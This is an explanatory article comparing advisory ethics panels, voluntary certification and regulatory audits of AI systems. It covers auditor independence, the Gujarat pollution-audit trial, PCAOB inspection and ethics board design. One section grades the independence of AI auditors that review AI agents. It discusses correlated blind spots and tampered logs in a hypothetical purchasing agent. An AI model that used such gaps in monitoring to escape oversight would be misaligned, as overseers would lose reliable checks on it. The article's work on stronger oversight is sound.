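# Ethics panels, voluntary certification and regulatory audits of AI systems compared

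## Three ways for outsiders to check an AI system

External assurance of artificial intelligence means having someone outside an organisation judge a claim about its AI system, or about how it builds and runs that system, so that others have good reason to believe or doubt the claim. The term comes from accountancy, where investors and lenders rely on outside auditors to examine books they cannot examine themselves. External assurance of AI takes three main forms. An advisory panel is a group of outside experts whom an organisation asks for ethical advice, which it is normally free to reject. Voluntary certification leads to a certificate stating that an organisation, product or person meets a published standard. A regulatory audit is an examination that a law requires, against criteria that the law sets or recognises, with penalties for failing to have it done.

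The AI assurance trade is young, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent reviewers were a fairly small part of it. The roadmap also acknowledges that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Part of the trouble is that the word "audit" has no settled meaning. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that people have used it for a journalist's investigation of a system from the outside, a company's own tests before launch, and nearly everything in between, so a buyer learns very little from hearing only that a product has been "audited".

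### Who counts as an outsider

The usual scheme sorts reviewers into three parties. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies share, defines them by their interest in the thing under review. The first party provides that thing or is itself under review. The second party has a user's interest in it, as an employer does when it tests hiring software before buying. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Even an outside consultant is doing a first-party review if they work under the provider's control.

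Writers on AI do not all follow the ISO/IEC definitions. Suppose a software company pays a consultancy to examine its product. Under those definitions, whether the consultancy is a first, second or third party depends on who controls the work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as a second party because it has a contract with the developer, and counts only reviewers with no such contract as third parties. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, require only that the reviewers come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another team in the same company. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that some people would call the consultancy a third party but would not call its work "external" oversight, because the developer pays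 for it.

From here on, a third party is a reviewer who is neither the organisation under review (the auditee) nor its customer or business partner. A reviewer paid by the auditee still counts, though the payment raises questions about incentives, which a separate section covers. Government inspectors also count as third parties. ISO/IEC give consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party because they represent users, but few people outside the standards world use the term that way.

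### The parts of an assurance engagement

The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, has set out what a review must contain before anyone should rely on it. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) lists five elements: a relationship among a reviewer, a responsible party and the intended users; a subject matter; suitable criteria; sufficient evidence; and a written report.

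A hypothetical company sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and it tells employers that the software treats women and men alike. Nobody can check that claim as it stands, because "alike" could mean equal shortlisting rates, equal error rates, or equal treatment of identical CVs with different names at the top. The criteria specify which meaning applies. IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different reviewers in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. It also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, such as "The software shall be fair." A criterion that might qualify is "Among applicants for the same post, women reach the shortlist at no less than 90% of the rate for men," though someone would still have to defend the choice of 90%.

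A reviewer can get evidence through what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests, or indirect verification, where the company runs the tests and the auditor examines how well it did so. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification is cheaper for a large company with its own audit staff, and Lam and colleagues, most of whom work at an audit firm, argue that it also spares auditors from vouching for their own testing. That is a fair point, but indirect verification leaves the auditor dependent on what the company chose to test and hand over.

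The report then states a conclusion, worded according to the type of engagement. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion on the claim. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the reviewer does less work and says only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Both are legitimate, but a casual reader may confuse them.

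A report also needs intended users. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, explains that at least one of them must be someone other than the party responsible for the information, although a board checking on its own managers can qualify. For the CV software, the users would be employers and perhaps also a regulator and the applicants. The five elements don't cover what happens after a bad report. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, treat post-audit action as a basic design feature. It belongs on any buyer's list too, because a finding may change nothing if nobody has to act on it.

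### Audit, certification and accreditation

ISO/IEC define an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements stated in advance. Lam and colleagues add that an external audit must reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that its readers can act on it, whereas an impact assessment may end in an open list of risks. Kim and colleagues distinguish audits from assurance. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after launch and with a punitive aim, while assurance also examines the process that produced the outcomes and tries to improve it along the way. This section uses "audit" in the wider sense because it is more convenient here. Assurance is the goal, and an audit is one means to it that can examine processes or outcomes, depending on its criteria.

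Certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met. A company's statement about itself is properly called a declaration, so "self-certified" is strictly a contradiction. A certificate covers a stated scope. The body that issued it repeats its checks to keep it valid, and may suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, a national body called UKAS does this work. In 2025 the UK government looked at the certificates people could use to show competence in AI assurance and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

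### What each form of review asks

An advisory panel considers whether an organisation should do something. A certifier considers whether the organisation or its product meets a standard, and a regulatory auditor considers whether it meets a legal duty. A panel may therefore reasonably advise against selling a product that is lawful and conforms to every clause of a standard.

Unlike certification and audits, most of an ethics panel's work counts as consulting under accountants' rules, because the client and the adviser agree the scope and the advice is generally for the client's use alone. IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance" and "audit" in such reports. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Panels still belong in the comparison because an organisation can publish its panel's advice,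 or merely mention that it has a panel, to win outsiders' trust. A panel can also consider questions for which nobody has yet written a standard.

The table gives the usual arrangements. Individual schemes depart from them, sometimes a long way.

| | Advisory panel | Voluntary certification | Regulatory audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The organisation | The organisation, by applying | The law, often on a fixed schedule or before sale or use |
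| Who sets the criteria | Often nobody in advance; the panel reasons from the question put to it | The body that owns the standard or scheme | Lawmakers, a regulator, or a standard that the law recognises |
| Who pays | Usually the organisation | Usually the applicant | Usually the auditee; the public, where a government agency inspects |
| What access the reviewer gets | Whatever the organisation agrees to show | Whatever the scheme demands, within the certificate's scope | Whatever the law secures; where it is silent, whatever the auditee grants |
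| What reaches the public | Whatever the organisation releases, unless the terms give the panel a right to publish | Usually the certificate and its scope, seldom the detailed findings | Whatever the law demands, which ranges from a summary to nothing |
| What follows a bad finding | The organisation may reject the advice | Refusal, correction, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | Depends on the law; the penalty may attach only to skipping the audit |

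Audits tend to be less public than outsiders expect. Lam and colleagues report that neither the results nor the procedures of most algorithm audits are published, often because the client's contract forbids it, and that many proposed laws would not require disclosure either. Even a published audit can mislead if the company manages the release. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting of an audit that HireVue, a hiring software company, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA.

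### Voluntary and advisory are separate properties

A review is voluntary if it isn't required, and advisory if its result isn't binding. Reviews are often both, which may be why people treat the two terms as the same, but a review can be one without the other.

A compulsory review can produce a result that is only advice. For example, a statute could require every city council to consult an ethics panel before buying facial recognition, but let the council buy the system whatever the panel advises. A vendor can also enter a review voluntarily and be bound by the result. The CV-screening vendor, for example, might have no legal duty to hold a certificate but promise a bank, in a sales contract, that it will obtain one and keep it. If the certifier withdraws the certificate, the bank can end the contract. The contract makes the result binding, since a statement of conformity, as ISO/IEC note,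 "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A company could bind itself to an ethics panel in the same way, by agreeing in writing not to release a product without the panel's consent.

Arrangements like the bank's are becoming more common, according to the British trade association techUK in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), which describes investors asking for assurance evidence before they invest and purchasing departments starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. techUK has a part in building this market, so it has reason to see demand for it. Still, it is plausible that pressure from investors and buyers leads firms to seek assurance. One company told the US government that firms have few incentives to commission external audits unless the law, their clients or their partners demand them. Its comment appears in *Required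 Evaluations* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that favoured compulsory independent evaluation "where warranted". Opponents told the agency that accepted standards did not yet exist and that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others answered that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. The objection about standards seems harder to meet, because a law can make audits compulsory before anyone has worked out good criteria for them.

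### A model, a system or an organisation

Any of the three forms of review can target a model, a deployed system or an organisation. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, here a CV into a score. A deployed system is the model and everything around it in use: the data employers feed in, the cut-off they choose, and the recruiter who follows or overrides the ranking. An organisation is the company, with its staff, policies, security and usual ways of making decisions.

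A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the invented vendor's software (these figures are also invented). One employer interviews the top half of the ranking, which contains 520 men and 480 women, so women are selected at about 92% of the men's rate. Another employer interviews only the top tenth, which contains 130 men and 70 women, and the figure drops to about 54%. The model and the scores are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who examined only the scores, and not the employers' cutoffs, could miss most of the problem.

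Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for this mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from a partial or simplified piece of it. They focus on developers of the most capable models, where stolen model files or systems used only inside the company can cause harm that no test of the public product would catch. The point also applies to less advanced software. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a testing method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. True or not, the accuracy claim had no bearing on how the company had obtained its pictures of faces, which was the subject of legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union.

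Checking only the organisation can miss a bad product, since tidy procedures can still produce one. Kim and colleagues therefore examine both the organisation and the product, by interviewing the people around a system and inspecting its data, models and test results, but they say their method does not establish that better process causes better outcomes. Findings can also go out of date, because vendors update models and customers change settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached may mislead within days or weeks.

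An advisory panel reviewing the CV-screening vendor might discuss whether software should mark people down for gaps in their employment, given who tends to have them, and whether applicants should know that a machine read their CV first. The panel will not find out whether the ranking favours men unless someone runs tests and shows it the results. A certifier working from a management system standard, which concerns how an organisation runs its processes, would ask who approves a new version of the model, how the vendor records risks, and whether complaints reach anyone with the power to act on them. The vendor could do all of this properly and still sell the ranking described above. A regulatory auditor would calculate whatever the law names, such as selection rates by sex and race under New York City's rules for hiring tools. In the European Union, the vendor would instead undergo a conformity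 assessment, in which a provider shows before sale that a product satisfies legal requirements. An audit confined to selection rates by sex and race would not cover age or disability, and it would not show whether the top-ranked applicants are any good at the job.

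## Testing whether a reviewer is independent

A third-party reviewer may still depend on the organisation it reviews for income, evidence and future work. Anyone deciding how far to trust its report will learn more by asking exactly how the organisation could put pressure on it than by treating independence as something a reviewer either has or lacks, as professional codes mostly do. Most of the answers are in the contract between the two, which is worth asking to see.

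### Eight questions about a reviewer

The vendor in these examples is the invented company whose software ranks job applicants.

1. Who selects the reviewer? If the vendor does, it can sound out several firms, ask how each would treat a borderline result, and hire the most accommodating one. A vendor that drops its auditor after seeing a bad draft has probably done something like this.
2. Who pays, and on what terms? The worst arrangement ties the fee to the result, for instance by making the last instalment due only when the vendor "accepts" the report. A price too low to cover the testing is also a bad sign.
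3. Who can dismiss the reviewer? If the vendor can end the contract at will, an awkward auditor may disappear halfway through and a second one may deliver a clean report, with no reader any the wiser.
4. What other business do the two share? An auditor who helped to design the ranking software is marking its own work. One that hopes to sell the vendor a large consulting project has a reason to stay friendly.
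5. Who sets the scope? The vendor might ask for a test of the top half of the ranking when most of its customers interview only the top tenth.
6. Who controls access to the evidence? The reviewer may receive a spreadsheet of results that the vendor's own staff produced, with no means of telling whether they tested the version that customers use.
7. Who decides on publication? A vendor that commissions three audits and publishes the best one has misled its readers even if every word of that audit is true. Letting the vendor correct factual errors in a draft is reasonable, but letting it edit the conclusions is not.
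8. Who checks the reviewer? If nobody ever repeats any of the reviewer's work, and nobody could stop it from practising, it risks little by being careless or kind.

How a reviewer is selected, paid and dismissed, and what other business it shares with the company, affect what it wants to find, while scope, evidence and publication terms affect what it can find and report. A reviewer can do well on the first set of factors and badly on the second, or the reverse. For example, a university team that takes no money may have to work from whatever files the company sends. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of the most capable models usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and these developers can do much to shape the timing, scope and publication of the result.

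### When leniency pays

The payment question deserves a closer look because nearly every paid review raises it. Suppose a reviewer has found something bad at a client. Let *F* be the future fees it expects to lose by reporting the problem, *p* the chance that someone later exposes a lenient report, and *D* the cost of exposure in fines, lost accreditation and lost clients. A reviewer who cares only about money will be lenient when

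*F* > *p* × *D*

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose an adverse report costs the reviewer $300,000 in expected fees, and exposure for leniency would cost it $2 million. Leniency is then more profitable than honesty if the chance of exposure is below 15%. At 5%, the expected penalty is only $100,000, but at 20% it is $400,000, which exceeds the lost fees.

Other business with the company under review raises the break-even point. If an adverse report would also put $200,000 of expected consulting income at risk, *F* rises to $500,000 and the break-even point to 25%, so a 20% chance of exposure is no longer enough to keep the reviewer honest. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies,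 one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The chance of exposure, *p*, is the chance that someone rechecks the work multiplied by the chance that the recheck can show a bad report to be wrong. If an inspector rechecks 20% of reports but can prove leniency in only half of the bad ones, *p* is 10%, the expected penalty falls to $200,000, and leniency is profitable again.

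The model is crude, because many reviewers would report the problem whatever they were paid, and others may soften their findings without weighing what they stand to gain or lose. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If this were the only source of bias, changing the incentives would do little good. Duflo and colleagues were able to test whether changing them helps.

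### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile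 plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, covering the audit years 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By lottery, 233 plants entered a reformed system and 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had four parts:

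- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and at the same spot, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
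- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. They also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, where a reading attracts less attention than a spotless one, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range.

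Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the drop did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This is hard to explain if bias is purely psychological, since only the firms' incentives differed between the two systems.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. In the original paper, however, nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and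 the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, since the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so for small breaches.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus contributed. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

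### How far the result carries over to AI

The finding that auditors shade their reports for the clients who pay them probably applies to AI audits too, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The remedy is harder to transfer, because a backcheck works when two teams can measure the same thing in the same way and should get nearly the same number. Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant.

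A second reviewer can check some AI audits by repeating a calculation, such as how often hiring software selected women and men from a stored set of applications. A large discrepancy then needs explaining. But two honest reviewers judging whether a chatbot has "adequate" protection against misuse may choose different tests and disagree. Their disagreement doesn't show that the first reviewer was lenient, so a lenient auditor has little to fear from a second review. This is a practical reason to insist on the IAASB's requirement that different reviewers should reach reasonably consistent results from the same criteria.

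A commissioner can make rechecking easier by having the reviewer keep the exact version of the system, the test data, the settings and the raw outputs. A second team can then repeat the tests even after the vendor has updated the product. If the conclusion rests on judgement, the second team can at least check whether the first did the work it described. Gujarat's auditors often had not, so this check would catch more problems than it might seem to.

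Random assignment also needs a pool of more or less interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Such a pool might already exist, or soon grow, for ordinary hiring or credit software. It is much harder to assemble one for the most capable models, and a reviewer may need weeks to understand the system before testing anything. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the auditor has to put effort into learning about the client.

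The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator's willingness to act. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants. A vendor would have much less reason to change anything if an honest AI audit went to a regulator with no power to penalise, or to a customer with no right to cancel.

### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing has a larger, permanent version of Gujarat's backchecks. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers, question the staff,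 and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm cannot replace an inspector it dislikes.

In the model, inspection raises *p*, and the power to fine or exclude raises *D*. *F* does not change, because the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors whom the board could inspect with auditors whom it could not, because some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Among foreign companies listed in the United States, auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting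 Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after the inspection regime began, as they would if they trusted the figures more. Both results favour inspection, but neither is as direct as Gujarat's, because nobody re-audited the companies and the researchers had to infer audit quality from indirect signs.

The board's own results are weaker evidence. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that the board's latest annual reports on the six largest US audit firms showed improvement. Better audits would produce that result, but so would more lenient inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect. The board is also reviewing how it inspects. Its chair set out plans to revamp the inspection programme in June 2026, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. In July the board named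 12 people to a council on modernising inspections, and Bramwell (2026) lists them in *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*.

AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to fill that role for audits of the most capable models. It would work to government-approved standards and have the power to revoke accreditation. Its inspectors would also face the measurement problem, because they could easily check whether an auditor had run the tests it reported but would find it harder to judge whether those were the right tests.

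### Remedies for client payment

A common objection to compulsory audits is that a law can force a company to buy an audit without making the auditor honest. This happened in Gujarat, where plants that failed to file a report risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, and they usually responded by buying a cheap, false one. Compulsion may even make the problem worse, because it brings in customers who want the document but don't care about its contents.

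The objection is sound when the client chooses and pays the reviewer, but a mandate need not allow that. Random assignment reduces *F* directly. If the auditee did not choose the reviewer and cannot drop it, the reviewer loses little or no future work by issuing an adverse report. The auditee could still bribe the reviewer, which is why Duflo and colleagues see assignment and backchecks as complements.

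Pooled fees also reduce an auditor's financial dependence on the vendor it audits. In a hypothetical scheme, 40 software vendors each pay $50,000 a year into a fund run by a regulator. The $2 million covers 40 audits at $45,000 each and leaves $200,000, enough to recheck eight of them at $25,000 apiece. No vendor can reward or punish its auditor through the fee. But pooling does little good if vendors still choose their auditors, because an auditor known to be lenient will attract more of them, and the fund will pay it for each one.

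Rotation makes the client change its reviewer every few years, which limits the future fees that any one client can offer. Its record here is poor: Gujarat already had a three-year limit when the auditors were filing false reports, probably because a reputation for leniency also attracts other clients. Congress considered requiring rotation of audit firms in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but left it out, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it. Rotation also loses what the outgoing reviewer has learned about the system, which is a significant drawback when the system is complicated.

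A cooling-off period stops people from moving directly between the reviewer and the auditee. It addresses auditors who hope for a job at the client and former employees who review their old colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend it in both directions, along with disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. None of these measures changes the fee arrangement, so they are best seen as additions to assignment or inspection.

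Paying reviewers from public funds, or having officials do the work, removes the client's fee but doesn't guarantee good reviews. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because it thought government inspections had failed.

A private customer can copy some of this without waiting for a law. A bank that buys hiring software could choose the reviewer from its own list, have the vendor pay the fee into an account the bank controls, and require the reviewer to send the report to the bank and the vendor at the same time. The reviewer would then look to the bank for its next job. But the bank's interests may not match those of the people applying to work there.

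Gujarat adopted random assignment permanently, and J-PAL reports that in 2015 the state introduced software that allots auditors to plants at random, without any say from the auditor or the regulator. Plants pay a fixed price. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 include only some of these safeguards. They provide for randomised selection and bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to guidelines the government may issue later. One expert it quotes warns that the new agency in charge of the auditors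 could itself give way to industry or government if it is not kept independent. Pollution boards also need staff to act on audit reports, and 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state boards were vacant.

### Grading independence when the auditor uses AI

Auditors have begun to use AI systems to do some of the checking. An outside firm's AI reviewer might run on the same underlying model as the purchasing software it reviews. If that model has a blind spot, both systems may miss the same fault, regardless of how the auditor is paid or how honest the people are.

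In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence in three respects, each from 0 to 3. Their scale is for audits of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. This is a simplified version of it.

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | An outside organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor |
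| Which technical components the two share | The same model, tools and hosting | A different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | At most a shared cloud provider | No shared AI component, or checks by fixed rules that anyone can rerun, on separately obtained data |
| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed | The agent itself | The operator or the company supplying the model | The supplier, by inventing records before they enter a sealed log | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

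The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the auditee's model and relied on the agent's account of itself. A company that won't disclose which components its system uses can get no more than 1 in the second respect.

The case for grading shared components rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent and the AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. Both miss the same fault 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated, and 10% of the time if their misses coincide perfectly, in which case the auditor adds nothing. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance that either one misses a fault and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors of the same kind is worth no more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a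 test in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes.

They then apply the scale to an imaginary purchasing agent with four kinds of fault, including a duplicate invoice and a log that an operator rewrites afterwards. An internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs catches and reports 5.9% of the faults of two kinds and none of the other two. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family but has tamper-evident records reaches 8.9% on the kinds it handles worst. An internal team with separate technology and the best evidence reaches 51.6%. On these numbers, hiring an outside firm without checking that its technology is separate from the auditee's would be a poor use of money.

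The 5.9% comes from a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose its inputs rather than measuring them, and they say nobody should quote its outputs as detection rates for real systems. Reasonable changes to two inputs move the 5.9% anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. The model also ignores false alarms and anything human auditors find for themselves.

In the model, an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it catches, which looks high compared with the evidence from Gujarat. In Gujarat's old system, about 44% of readings exceeded the limit, and auditors passed off roughly two-thirds of those as compliant, which implies a reporting rate nearer 35%. Using 35% in the model cuts the worst-case score of its best client-paid arrangement from 77% to 30%. The comparison is rough, since many of Gujarat's auditors hid violations they had never measured, but it suggests that the model understates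 the damage client payment can do.

The single overall grade can also mislead. In the model, the internal team with separate technology gets an overall 1, yet in the worst case it does better than an arrangement graded 2 in all three respects (51.6% against 45.8%). Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Even three high grades would not show whether the auditor tested the right things. A perfectly secure log can still omit half of what happened, so they also ask the auditor to state what each record covers and omits.

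## Setting up and running an advisory ethics panel

An organisation that sets up an ethics panel usually writes the panel's rules, so most panels would do badly on the eight questions about a reviewer's independence. Some panels have probably still changed a company's plans, and an organisation that wants useful advice can avoid the most common mistakes.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper uses "ethics board" to include committees of a company's own staff. It addresses developers of advanced AI, but a hospital or a software vendor faces much the same choices. Its advice rests on argument and a handful of cases, because nobody had measured which designs work best.

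The boards at Axon and Meta show how widely designs can differ. Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest American maker of police body cameras, founded its board in 2018. Meta's Oversight Board rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

| | Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Meta's Oversight Board (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11, later 12 | 22 |
| Legal form | A group of individuals who advised the company | A trust, funded by Meta, that pays for a separate company, which contracts with the members |
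| First members | Axon chose them | A formation committee chose them |
| Working time | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | Part-time work |
| Pay | $5,000 a year, $5,000 per meeting, and travel | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Force of decisions | Advice only | Binding on individual pieces of content |

### Responsibilities and legal form

An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases of models and research, help with risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Whoever sets up the board should avoid giving it all six roles. Reviewing risk management takes a lot of time and requires expertise that few ethics board members have. Schuett and colleagues also warn that if a board helps with risk assessments, other teams may do their own less thoroughly.

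Part-time outsiders are better suited to interpreting principles. Google's 2018 AI principles included "be socially beneficial", and a board could have decided whether releasing an easily misused model would violate that principle. The invented CV-screening vendor's panel could likewise decide what a promise to treat applicants with respect rules out. Panels can also hear from whistleblowers if staff know whom to call. According to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), one board member served as an ombudsperson whom Axon's employees could contact with ethical concerns.

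The legal form affects what a board can find out and what it can enforce. A committee of employees learns more about what happens inside the company, but management can disband it, and giving unwelcome advice may harm its members' careers. A separate legal entity can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions, though if the company breaks the contract, the worst it faces is a claim for damages. A looser group of outside individuals, like Axon's, is quick to set up but has only the rights the company has agreed to.

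### Choosing and keeping members

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, and that the board should fill later vacancies itself so that the company can't steer it over time. But a board that picks its own successors may keep choosing people like its existing members, which worried some of Axon's board members. Meta's board reduces this risk a little by taking suggestions from the public. Its members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Members should never be removed for their opinions on substantive questions.

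Most boards have 10 to 20 members. They need technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and somebody who knows what it is like to be affected by the product. People with that experience can be hard to recruit, and a company can end up without its best-informed critics even if it invited them. Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join its board, but most of them declined, and an open letter criticised the board's composition and working principles. The board went ahead and admitted that it was less diverse than it should be.

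Axon paid $15,000 a year to each member who attended both meetings, so 11 members would have cost $165,000 plus travel. Some members refused the money or gave it to charity. $15,000 seems unlikely to sway a law professor with a full-time job. Nobody will put in serious hours unpaid, but a six-figure salary for part-time work could make a member reluctant to do anything that might end it.

### Votes and binding decisions

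Voting rules can decide a close case. Axon's board once voted eight to four against going ahead with a pilot project. If its rules had required a 67% majority, a motion to advise against the pilot would have failed, because eight out of twelve is 66.7%. A motion to approve the pilot, with four votes, would also have failed. The panel's charter should therefore specify what happens when no motion passes, and the cautious default is to delay the product. The panel also needs the power to call its own meetings, because it cannot respond to an emergency if it meets only at the company's request.

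Few companies will agree to be bound by an ethics panel's decisions. As of 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board, Meta's, that could make binding decisions. They describe a compromise in which the company's directors may override the panel, but only by the same majority as the panel reached. A panel without that power can still publish its advice, and its members can resign. Staff and shareholders may then support the panel. These measures depend on someone outside the boardroom learning of the dispute, so the terms of publication matter more for an advisory panel than for a binding one.

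### Money, information and staff

Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year as of 2023. Meta paid the money into a trust several years in advance, so it could not cut off funding right after an unwelcome ruling. A smaller company could similarly put two years of its panel's costs into an account that the panel controls.

Information is harder to secure than money. An outside panel sees what the company shows it, and the company can leave things out or bury them in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise checking management's account against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees. They doubt that a panel would gain much by commissioning its own audit, because they think a company willing to be audited would hire the auditor itself. That seems too pessimistic, since a panel may want a test that the company never thought of running. If the panel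 suspects the CV software of penalising mothers, for example, one small test could settle the matter.

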